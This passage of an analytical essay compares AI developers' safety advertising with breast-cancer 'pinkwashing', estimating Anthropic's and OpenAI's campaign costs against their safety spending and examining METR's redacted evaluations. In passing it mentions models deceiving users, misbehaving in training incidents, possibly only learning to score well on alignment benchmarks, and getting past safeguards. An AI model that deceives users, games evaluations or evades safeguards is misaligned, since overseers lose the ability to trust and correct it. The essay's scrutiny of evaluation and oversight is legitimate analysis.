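A ratio above 1 means the developer spent more on publicising its commitment to safety than on safety itself. For the American Express campaign for the Statue of Liberty, the ratio of campaign cost to gift was about 3.4.

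Developers rarely publish either figure, but a judge may be able to work out the lowest and highest that each could be. The ratio then has a range:

lowest ratio = lowest *C* ÷ highest *S*

highest ratio = highest *C* ÷ lowest *S*

The campaign cost more than safety spending if even the lowest estimate of the ratio between them is above 1, and less if even the highest is below 1. Suppose a campaign cost between $20 million and $60 million and safety spending was between $40 million and $200 million. The ratio is then between 0.1 and 1.5, so the judge can't say which was larger.

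A donation cap like Yoplait's gives the maximum value of *S*. AI developers don't cap their safety spending, so whoever is judging the campaign has to look for limits in their accounts.

### Why sales and marketing is the wrong line

The sales and marketing line in Anthropic's accounts would be a very poor measure of what the campaign cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. Futurum's account predates the public filing, so it needs checking against the filing's accounting notes.

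For example, if a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of sales and marketing expense. A company that counted only its own share would record $80 of revenue and no marketing expense for the same sale. If 25% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had come through cloud companies on these hypothetical terms, its sales and marketing expense would have included about $850 million kept by those companies, before any spending on advertising.

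Other selling costs have little to do with safety either. Sacra reports that Anthropic committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to a network of partner companies, for training, technical support and joint market development. Anthropic also pays the salaries of the people who sell Claude to banks and law firms.

The accounts are more useful for setting an outer limit. Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. An amendment a week later added the third quarter. Rijo gives revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so total operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting the costs that clearly weren't advertising leaves the most that Anthropic could have spent on it:

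| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total operating costs | 17.52 |
| Less compute and infrastructure | 9.86 |
| Less matching of employees' charitable gifts | 1.96 |
| Less pay in shares, estimated | 1.15 |
| Everything else | 4.55 |

The estimate for share-based pay comes from Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which Sacra puts at 15 percent. That margin excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, so together they roughly equal the gap of about $3.1 billion between the adjusted profit and the actual loss.

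So Anthropic can't have spent more than about $4.5 billion on its safety campaign that quarter. But that sum also had to cover cash salaries, the cloud companies' share, offices and lawyers, so the limit is much too loose to show whether the campaign cost more than the company's safety work.

### What AI companies spend on advertisements

Television is the best-documented part of their advertising. The measurement firm iSpot compiled estimates for Marketing Brew (2026) of what five companies spent on ordinary scheduled television in the United States, which excludes streaming:

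| Company | 2025 | January 1 to April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (AI products) | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |

Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that the companies were on a "full-on ad blitz to build trust". But trust is much broader than safety. A customer may trust a chatbot to get a spreadsheet right without having a view on whether AI could escape human control.

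Most of the advertisements promoted products. Google's 2026 Super Bowl commercial showed a mother and son using its model Gemini to picture their new home. Anthropic's first brand campaign, "Keep thinking", started in September 2025. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) described it as a multimillion-dollar campaign on streaming services, in newspapers and on outdoor sites in a dozen cities. According to iSpot, one of the campaign's commercials promoted Claude as a partner in solving complex problems.

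Anthropic's own Super Bowl commercials are harder to classify. They had headlines such as "Deception" and "Betrayal", and Fortune (2026) gives their tagline as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." That is a promise about advertising, so it doesn't belong in a safety campaign as defined here, though someone who thinks advertisers could manipulate chatbot users might include it. Anthropic didn't disclose the cost (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but Marketing Brew puts a 30-second slot at around $8 million. At that price, the one commercial Anthropic planned to show during the game would account for more than a third of its television spending to April 20.

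The clearest safety message is in "There's hope in hard questions", a commercial for Claude. Hall (2026), in *Mother’s new Anthropic ad*, reported that the advertising agency Mother launched it in July 2026. It opens on a burning house, then shows a crowd under facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while voices ask whether people can trust AI and who will hit the brakes. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it as a message about extinction. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*, it cast Anthropic as the good guy of AI.

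Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the cost of this commercial or of its advertising as a whole. The largest estimate is more than $1 billion in advertising spending by the end of the year, from projections covered in Meio & Mensagem's *Orçamento publicitário da Anthropic dispara pré-IPO* (2026), a Brazilian trade report from late October.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the television data. Anthropic spent $21.1 million on television over 110 days, a rate of about $70 million a year, or 7 percent of the projected total. Most of the money may have gone to online, outdoor and foreign advertising, or the budget may have increased sharply later in the year, as the report's headline suggests. The projection could also be too high. It is best used as a deliberately high estimate of the campaign's cost.

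### Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026

The third quarter is the best period to test because the "hard questions" commercial and Anthropic's measurement of its safety research both date from July.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter was $9.863 billion, slightly more than the earlier rough estimate of $9.6 billion. This figure and the first-half expense reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) add up to Sacra's nine-month total of $18.808 billion.

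Safety research took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute. If all $9.863 billion of compute had gone to research, safety research's share would have been about $590 million. Some of the compute served customers, so at that share safety research used less than this. Total safety spending could still be higher, because the estimate leaves out staff and any work that Anthropic didn't count as safety research.

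A low estimate of the campaign's cost is $18 million, which is what Anthropic would have spent on television in three months at its early-2026 pace. A high estimate is $250 million, a quarter of the projected $1 billion. Both estimates count every advertisement in the category as a safety advertisement.

| Share of compute used for research | Safety compute | Ratio with a $18 million campaign | Ratio with a $250 million campaign |
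|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $592 million | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| 73% | $432 million | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 50% | $296 million | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 25% | $148 million | 0.12 | 1.69 |

Even if every advertisement had been about safety, the campaign would have cost more than the safety compute only if research used less than about 42 percent of Anthropic's compute. The 73 percent in the table comes from one developer's accounts, as Gan reported, and may not apply to Anthropic.

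The high estimate could still be too low for this quarter. If Anthropic spent $500 million on advertising between July and September, half of the projected $1 billion, the ratio at 73 percent would rise to about 1.2. But that assumes every advertisement was about safety, which is far too harsh. If a tenth of the $500 million paid for safety messages, the campaign cost $50 million, and the ratio would be 0.34 even in the table's bottom row.

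A critic might also count Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action and its lobbying as campaign costs. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put the lobbying at $1.6 million for the first quarter. Adding one $20 million gift and that quarter's lobbying raises the cost of the $50 million campaign to about $72 million and brings the ratio in the bottom row to just under 0.5.

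Including staff costs, however, raises safety spending relative to the cost of the campaign. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives a headcount of about 5,300 and $2.2 billion of share-based pay for the first half of 2026, or about $415,000 per person for six months. If 300 of those people (an invented number) worked on safety and received the average, their share-based pay alone would add about $60 million a quarter to safety spending. The campaign also has staff, but its communications team would have to be very large to offset this.

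On this evidence, Anthropic's safety campaign very probably cost less than its safety work in the third quarter. This conclusion depends on a measurement from a single week and a projected advertising budget, which are too uncertain to support a precise ratio. The strict lower bound on the ratio of campaign cost to safety spending is close to zero, because nobody outside the company knows what the one clear safety commercial cost. An accuser would need that lower bound to be above 1 to show that the campaign cost more.

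### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI hasn't made a public filing like Anthropic's, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that the writer Ed Zitron obtained the figures and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Just under $17 billion of those costs, or nearly half, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

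Its television advertising cost $65.5 million that year. OpenAI hasn't published the share of compute that went to safety, so the best available calculation shows what the ratio would be at various shares. This table treats all the payments to Microsoft as compute and, once again, every television advertisement as a safety advertisement:

| Safety's share of the Microsoft payments | Safety compute | Ratio of TV advertising to safety compute |
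|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $17 million | 3.9 |
| 0.4% | $68 million | 0.96 |
| 1% | $170 million | 0.39 |
| 3% | $510 million | 0.13 |

Television alone would have cost more than safety compute only if safety received less than about 0.4 percent of the payments. That seems unlikely for a company that employs alignment researchers. But the Superalignment team's trouble getting chips in 2023 and 2024 shows that a pledged share is not a reliable guide to the actual share.

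The available data don't include OpenAI's total advertising budget, and television may be a small part of it, as it seems to be for Anthropic. It's also unclear whether any of OpenAI's television advertising was about safety. Its 2026 Super Bowl commercial presented AI as a tool for builders. OpenAI's ratio of safety campaign costs to safety spending could therefore be as low as zero, and the data are too limited to set an upper bound.

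The comparison is harder still for Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their television advertising budgets for AI are known, but they have enormous businesses outside advanced AI, so their company-wide accounts would be of little use in working out how much they spend on making models safe.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also presents its commitment to safety to investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal form, which requires it to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the same wording on its cover and offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $61 billion at the middle of that range.

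Amodei has connected this commitment with winning customers, though the cover doesn't. According to Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, he said that putting safety first had reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors'.

This is good evidence that Anthropic has a commercial reason to be known for safety. It doesn't show that the company is insincere, since a carmaker can sell more cars by making better brakes. It also doesn't show how many customers chose Claude for its safety, because Amodei was describing his own company's appeal and gave no figures.

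If safety attracts customers, some safety spending also helps sell the product. A bank might choose Claude because Anthropic spends heavily on testing it. That money would still be safety spending, because the tests find the same faults whatever the company's motive.

The filing also covers ways safety can cost Anthropic money, including safeguards that limit or delay new models, according to Sacra's summary of the risks. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Cutting off all of those customers could cost far more than the quarter's safety compute. Some of the violations were presumably commercial and not dangerous, so not all of that revenue would be given up for safety. But *S* leaves out any revenue that a company does give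 up for safety.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought it wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic stressed the risks of AI in a television commercial in July and played them down for investors in October. That would be a fair reason to doubt the campaign, but the ratio of campaign cost to safety spending couldn't show it.

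The "hard questions" commercial may not have helped sales anyway. Gioino argues that talking about safety makes people think of danger, and that airlines had learned this by the 1930s, when they kept mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements. Pan Am ran a reassurance campaign in the 1980s, and then a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told her that this finally convinced the industry to stop advertising itself as safe.

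Her explanation is plausible, but the polls she cites measure attitudes to AI in general, so they don't show how the commercial affected them. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire. The corporate buyers Amodei had in mind may have reacted differently.

### How the ratio misleads

Some of the most effective safety publicity costs almost nothing. In early 2026, Anthropic had a public dispute with the US Defense Department, which Amodei had pressed about autonomous weapons and surveillance. OpenAI's own deal with the department became public on February 28. The next day, US downloads of Claude rose by about 76,000, or 69 percent, to 185,510, while downloads of ChatGPT rose less than 4 percent, according to figures in Digiday. The news coverage would not appear in an advertising budget.

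A safety message can't account for the whole jump, since some people may have been objecting to OpenAI's deal and others were just curious. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that paid subscriptions to Claude more than doubled in early 2026, and lists new products, viral marketing and the dispute as causes. Still, a developer that gets its reputation from interviews, essays and news stories will have a low ratio even if it does little to deserve that reputation.

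A developer that never mentions safety can look better on the ratio of campaign cost to safety spending than one that spends far more on safety. Suppose one developer spends $500 million on safety and $50 million on publicizing it, while a second spends $1 million on safety and never mentions it. Their ratios are 0.1 and zero. The second isn't safety-washing, because it makes no claim, but it is probably the more dangerous company. Anyone who publishes a ratio should therefore print both amounts next to it.

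The ratio also gives developers a reason to keep their figures private. Critics can argue over Anthropic's 6 percent only because Anthropic published it, and other developers may decide not to publish theirs. A judge can reduce this incentive by not treating missing figures as favourable. If a developer gives no evidence of any safety spending, the lowest possible *S* is zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

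Changes in the price of compute can change the ratio even when the safety work stays the same. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under its more expensive short-term contracts. If it could have rented the same machines for $3 billion on long contracts (an invented figure), the $590 million ceiling would fall to about $470 million. The $120 million difference would be extra rent for the same safety research.

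A ratio below 1 is very easy for the largest AI developers to achieve, and growth makes it easier every year. Sacra reports that Anthropic's contracts, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, require payments of $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Six percent of that is about $4.2 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for four quarters like the third. An advertising budget of $1 billion, all counted as safety campaigning, would fall from 0.42 of the ceiling to 0.24 while safety's share of compute stayed the same.

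A low ratio doesn't show that the safety work succeeded either. Two developers could each spend $100 million on research and run equally expensive campaigns, and their ratios would be the same even if one found a reliable way to catch models that deceive their users while the other repeated old experiments. If a safety team learned to run its experiments with half the compute and returned the rest, the developer's ratio would go up even though its models were just as safe as before.

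## When the seller also makes the hazard

Breast Cancer Action coined "pinkwashing" to criticize companies that make or sell the thing their campaigns are against. An AI developer may still face that charge even if it spends far more on safety than on advertising. The charge can't be judged from spending figures, because it depends on how much harm the product does, whether buyers know about the harm, and what the company is doing to reduce it.

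### Drill bits, fried chicken and alcohol

The hazard is hardest to establish for Baker Hughes, the oil services company that gave Komen $100,000 and shipped pink drill bits around the world. Opponents objected to the company's part in hydraulic fracturing, in which drillers pump fluid underground to release oil and gas, because some chemicals in the fluid are known or possible carcinogens. But the drill bits could contribute to cancer only indirectly, such as through contaminated drinking water, and it would be very hard to work out how many cancers, if any, came from wells that Baker Hughes equipped.

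KFC sold fried chicken in pink buckets. Breast Cancer Action responded with a campaign called "What the Cluck?", arguing that high-fat diets are linked to cancer. Komen replied that KFC reached women whom other advertising in their neighbourhoods had missed. This is a good defence if some of those women went for screening because of a bucket, but Komen's figure of 600,000 mammograms a year covered those funded by its partnerships in general. At $150 each (an invented price), KFC's $4 million would have paid for about 27,000. The evidence that fried food causes breast cancer is much weaker than the evidence that alcohol does.

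Alcohol is the clearest case. Marissa Hall, a public health researcher at the University of North Carolina, says 5 to 16 percent of US breast cancers are attributable to it. With roughly 300,000 new cases a year, that would be 15,000 to 48,000 cases. Yet drinks companies can put a pink ribbon on a bottle without asking permission or donating anything, because the ribbon has no trademark restrictions, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Pink ribbon marketing on alcohol reveals need for ‘pinkwashing’ awareness* (2024).

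Most drinkers don't know about the conflict. NEJM Clinician describes a 2024 survey of 6,800 US adults in which 37 percent believed that alcohol raises the risk of cancer and 53 percent weren't sure.

### An experiment with pink alcohol advertisements

Hall and her colleagues tested how such advertisements affect people's beliefs. In 2023 they randomly assigned 602 US adults to see one of two sets of three advertisements for beer, wine and liquor. The advertisements in one set mentioned breast cancer awareness or charities, while those in the other were standard ones for the same products. According to the trial registration, which Veeva reproduces, the standard advertisements matched the pink ones in overall design.

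The researchers first asked for people's opinions of the drinks and brands. They then told everyone about the link between alcohol and breast cancer, and asked how misleading the advertisements were. The table gives the average difference between the two groups, where a positive number means a higher score among people who saw the pink advertisements:

| Question | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
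| Does alcohol raise the risk of breast cancer? | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Would you buy this product? | −0.01 | 0.95 |
| Is this beer healthy? | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Is the beer company socially responsible? | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Do you like the beer brand? | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| After learning of the link: is the advertisement misleading? | 0.51 | under 0.001 |
| After learning of the link: should alcohol carry a breast cancer warning? | 0.23 | under 0.001 |

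The pink advertisements slightly improved opinions of the beer, but they did not make people more willing to buy it or change their beliefs about cancer risk. People rated healthfulness from 1 to 5, according to the registration copy on MedPath, so a difference of 0.16 is equivalent to about one person in six moving up one point.

Even that small effect is uncertain. The researchers compared three opinions for each of three drinks and found no such effect for wine or liquor. In nine independent comparisons with no real effect, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is about 37 percent. All three opinions of the beer moved the same way, but that may be only weak evidence of an effect, because a person who happens to like a brand will probably rate it well on everything.

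The evidence is much stronger on how people react after learning of a drink's link to cancer. In the experiment, viewers showed no sign of scepticism about a cancer charity's ribbon on the drink until they learned of the link. They then judged the pink advertisements more harshly than the standard ones. The experiment doesn't show whether they drank less afterwards.

### Warning about a danger while building it

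Critics make a similar charge against AI developers, which warn about dangers their own products may create. Anthropic is the most obvious target. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) reported the finding under a headline that mentioned the calls for a slowdown.

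Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate of Anthropic's current pace on well-specified tasks as 1.9 times its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this calculation on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without help from its own models.

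Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even at 1.4, Anthropic would be speeding up the process that its chief executive said was too fast.

Anthropic replies that stopping alone would achieve little. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's position earlier in 2026 was that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads. Anthropic has also argued since 2023 that safety researchers need frontier models, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems. On this view, a careful company that stayed out would leave the field to less careful ones and lose the ability to study that behaviour.

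A halt by the leader would still cause some delay, though the first argument is partly right. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of the next. If it stops, the most capable model arrives up to six months later and comes from the other company. Whether the world is better off depends on how much less careful that company is, and on whether the leader's progress was pushing its rivals to go faster, in which case the delay could be longer than six months.

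Every company in the race can make the same argument, that the others would carry on without it. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI improving itself in a repeating cycle) that "the labs could choose to stop" and that other people could stop them. Anthropic could reply that it has asked for a joint slowdown. That reply is sincere only if the company would accept one, and nobody can test that yet.

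The argument that safety work needs frontier models is convincing for some research, because it is hard to test whether a very capable model will deceive its users without having such a model. But this doesn't explain why a company needs to build the next one so quickly, or to sell it. Anthropic measured safety research at about 6 percent of its research compute, so most of the rest presumably went to something other than pure safety work. The company can fairly answer that the 6 percent excludes safety work that also serves other purposes, and that customers pay for the chips its safety researchers use. These points help explain why it builds commercial models, but not why it builds them so quickly.

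*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers some evidence of restraint, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. METR's estimate covers the trend since October 2025, so one kind of training could easily have slowed recently even as the overall pace doubled.

### How far the comparison with carcinogens goes

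The comparison with alcohol is fair in one important way, because in both cases the company that campaigns against the harm also profits from the product that may cause it. A brewer could also say that if it stopped brewing, people would drink another company's beer. That's probably true, but few people would think it justifies putting a cancer charity's ribbon on the can.

However, an AI developer claims that building models helps people control them, and the claim is sometimes right. Project Glasswing, for example, used a powerful model to help fix software. The brewer doesn't claim that brewing beer helps prevent cancer, and nothing that Baker Hughes or KFC sold could treat breast cancer.

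AI developers are also more open about the hazard than drinks companies are. The pink advertisements in Hall's experiment left out a fact that made people think the ads were misleading once they learned it, whereas Anthropic's "hard questions" commercial showed the danger. A company's warning about its own product does part of what a warning label does. But it can also make the company look trustworthy, and viewers don't learn from it how much the company is adding to the danger.

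The harm from AI is also harder to measure than the harm from alcohol. Researchers can compare cancer rates among people who drink different amounts and estimate alcohol's share of cases. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A critic who says that a particular model makes a catastrophe more likely may be right, but can't give an estimate comparable to Hall's 5 to 16 percent.

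This uncertainty doesn't clearly favour the developers, who are asking to be trusted but can't show that their safety work outweighs the risk they add. Still, anyone judging a developer should be careful about calling it a hypocrite based on a risk that experts can't yet measure.

Buyers also have less control over their own risk from AI than from alcohol. Someone who learns that alcohol causes cancer can lower her risk by drinking less, but cancelling her Claude subscription wouldn't protect her if an AI system caused a disaster. A label on AI products would protect her only if it changed what companies or governments did.

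An AI developer usually can't remove the hazard and keep the product. In 2008, Breast Cancer Action campaigned against Yoplait because its yogurt contained milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. General Mills, which sold Yoplait, pledged to stop using such milk and could still sell yogurt. An AI developer can add safeguards or withhold a dangerous ability, but much of the risk comes from the general capability that customers are paying for.

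### Conditions on money and access

A company that makes a hazard may also want a say over the people who study it. In Horne's example, Avon offered money with a ban on criticism. Avon sold cosmetics, and a group studying environmental causes of breast cancer might want to examine their ingredients.

Nobody appears to have documented an AI developer making the same demand of a safety researcher. The usual limits are on information, as these arrangements show:

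| Arrangement | What the outsiders got | What the company could control |
|---|---|---|
| Avon's reported offer | Money | Whether the group criticised Avon |
| OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project | Money, through a fund that a UK government institute created | Not the choice of projects, according to OpenAI |
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten working days of access to the model, plus internal information | It could edit METR's draft summary, though METR approved the final text |
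| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, interviews and free use of models | It could remove any non-public information |

The September terms are the most worrying of the three AI examples. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of its summary of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then review and edit it. METR disclosed this, and it wouldn't have had to approve a text it thought was false. But a reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether Anthropic softened a criticism or corrected a typo.

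METR had handled an earlier review better. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences, and advised people to read the original. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere.

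Anthropic did the opposite of what Avon reportedly wanted. It continued to work with METR after the criticism, and in October 2026 it gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

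### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks before the November assessment, from August 12 to October 29. Their combined effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but Lorica says they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

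METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note on redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for reaching them. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

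Avon's condition would have kept a group from stating an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic let METR state its conclusions publicly but withheld much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. This arrangement is far better than a ban on criticism, but it makes METR's independence very important.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did get free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that several AI companies have given it access and tokens. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Free tokens are a much weaker tie than shares. Access may be a stronger one, because an evaluator of this kind can't do its job without it and the company can withdraw it.

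In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The post quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

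These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to disbelieve its findings, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic and disclosed the ties itself. Friendly evaluators might still soften a judgement without noticing, and the redactions make that harder for others to detect.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a real safety argument for this, because rivals could have copied Anthropic's method if METR had explained exactly how the company doubled its pace. But a company that cared only about its trade secrets would have removed the same passages and could have given the same reason, so the redactions are little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

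It is also unclear whether the main conclusion hurt the company. A doubled pace may attract investors even if it alarms readers who worry about AI, and METR published the estimate ten days after Anthropic's public filing to sell shares. Anthropic therefore had less reason to suppress this finding than Avon would have had to suppress a study of its cosmetics. A better test of the arrangement would be a conclusion that alarmed both groups, such as evidence that a model on sale had got past its safeguards.

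The access did show that Anthropic had been more certain in public than in private. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

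The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the public sentence may well have been true. But it left out the company's doubt about a number that matters to its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public sentence would have had much less reason to suspect this.

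Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that it required redactions, though he would have liked fewer. He also urged Congress to subpoena the company for the full assessment. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without Anthropic choosing what to remove, and without its competitors necessarily seeing it.

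## Disclosure rules for charity tie-ins and their record

In October 2011, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, sent questionnaires about pink ribbon campaigns to at least 40 charities and over 130 companies, according to the law firm Venable's *Significant New and Higher Standards* (2012). The 19 questions covered information shoppers never see, including whether the company had a written contract with the charity and had given it an accounting. He also requested copies of every label and advertisement, which let his office compare what buyers had read with what companies had agreed to give.

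QNS's *Assures Transparency On Donations* (2012) reports that the year-long review covered nearly 150 companies. It says the campaigns had brought in substantial donations, but buyers often couldn't tell how their purchases would help. Schneiderman told ABC7 New York about a tumbler whose packaging promised 5 percent without naming the recipient.

### New York's five best practices

Schneiderman published his guidance, *Five Best Practices for Transparent Cause Marketing*, in October 2012. Ad Law Access' *New York AG Issues Best Practices for Cause Marketing* gives the fullest list of what companies should do:

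- Describe the promotion before people buy: the charity and its mission, the gift per purchase, any cap, minimum or flat gift, anything the customer has to do, and the start and end dates.
- State the gift in dollars or as a percentage of the retail price, and avoid words such as "profits" and "proceeds".
- Disclose what buyers wouldn't guess, such as a gift of goods instead of money, or a ribbon on a product that raises nothing.
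- Follow the same rules on social media.
- Publish the total raised when the campaign ends.

These disclosures would have exposed Yoplait's hidden cap and the sneakers that New Balance sold "just for awareness". The guidance also asks a company that caps its donations to limit how many marked products it makes, so that few people buy one after the donations stop. If the company gives $1 per item up to $100,000, it should make about 100,000 items.

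This gets harder when customers have to do something after buying, such as sending in a code. If the cap covers 100,000 codes and the company expects a quarter of buyers to send one in, it would make 400,000 items. If half send one in, the company reaches the cap after selling 200,000 items, and the other 200,000 carry a promise that no longer holds. A running total that buyers can look up is more reliable than a forecast. The guidance suggests one for social media campaigns, where a company can also stop the promotion when it reaches the cap.

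Companies had begun promising a donation to charity for each "like" on Facebook, and the usual state rules for tie-ins didn't apply because nobody had to buy anything.

Some honest wording may still confuse people. A company might call itself a "proud sponsor" of a charity and state its flat gift for the year. National Law Review's *Best Practices for Transparent Cause Marketing* notes that sponsors used to think this was enough to show that purchases wouldn't change the gift. After so many tie-ins, some buyers may assume that purchases increase it, so a cautious company might add a line saying they don't. The same article warns that a charity that posts details of a live campaign could, depending on the wording, appear to be advertising for its sponsor and owe federal tax on the value of that service.

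The best practices aren't law. To get companies to follow them, Schneiderman relied mainly on persuading Komen and the Breast Cancer Research Foundation, the country's two largest breast cancer charities, to adopt them. A company that wants either name on its product then has to accept the terms. But these agreements don't cover companies that print a pink ribbon without a charity partner.

He also proposed a standard donation label, like the nutrition label on food. It would have let a shopper compare two pink products in a few seconds, but the guidance included it only as something for companies to consider.

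### The Better Business Bureau's standard

The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, the charity-monitoring arm of the Better Business Bureau, has a shorter rule. Under its Standard 19, as printed in its *When Mental Shortcuts Get in the Way of Wise Giving* (2026), every appeal to buy should disclose the actual or expected part of the price that will go to the charity, how long the campaign lasts, and any maximum or guaranteed minimum donation. The wording is the same as in the version Horne quoted in 2013. The alliance is now revising all 20 of its charity standards, and its *BBB Charity Standards Revision Project* lists a senior official from New York's charities bureau among the advisers.

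Standard 19 applies to the charity, though the company usually writes the label. A charity that wants accreditation therefore has to get the disclosures from its corporate partner. Taking part is voluntary, and the alliance can't punish anyone who breaks the rule. It can refuse accreditation or, as Horne points out, report a deceptive promotion to government authorities, which then decide whether to act. The alliance has dropped about 9 percent of the charities that used its seal, either for failing a standard or for not sending updated information. It doesn't say how many of those failed Standard 19.

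The alliance's Standard 9 comes much closer to comparing a campaign's cost with the money it raises. It says that a charity should spend no more than 35 percent of the contributions from its fundraising on the fundraising itself. The alliance doesn't apply this limit to companies, but American Express's campaign can be measured against it. The company spent $6 million on advertising and gave $1.75 million, so its advertising cost 343 percent of its gift. But Standard 9 counts everything the fundraising brought in. If Jerry Welsh was right that the publicity raised ten times the company's own gift from other people, the total was about $19 million and the advertising cost 31 percent of it, which would meet the standard.

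The 31 percent figure depends on Welsh's unverified estimate and on counting the whole $6 million as fundraising, though much of that money was meant to sell credit cards. The alliance also allows a charity over the limit to try to show that its spending was reasonable, for instance because its cause carries a stigma.

### State and British law

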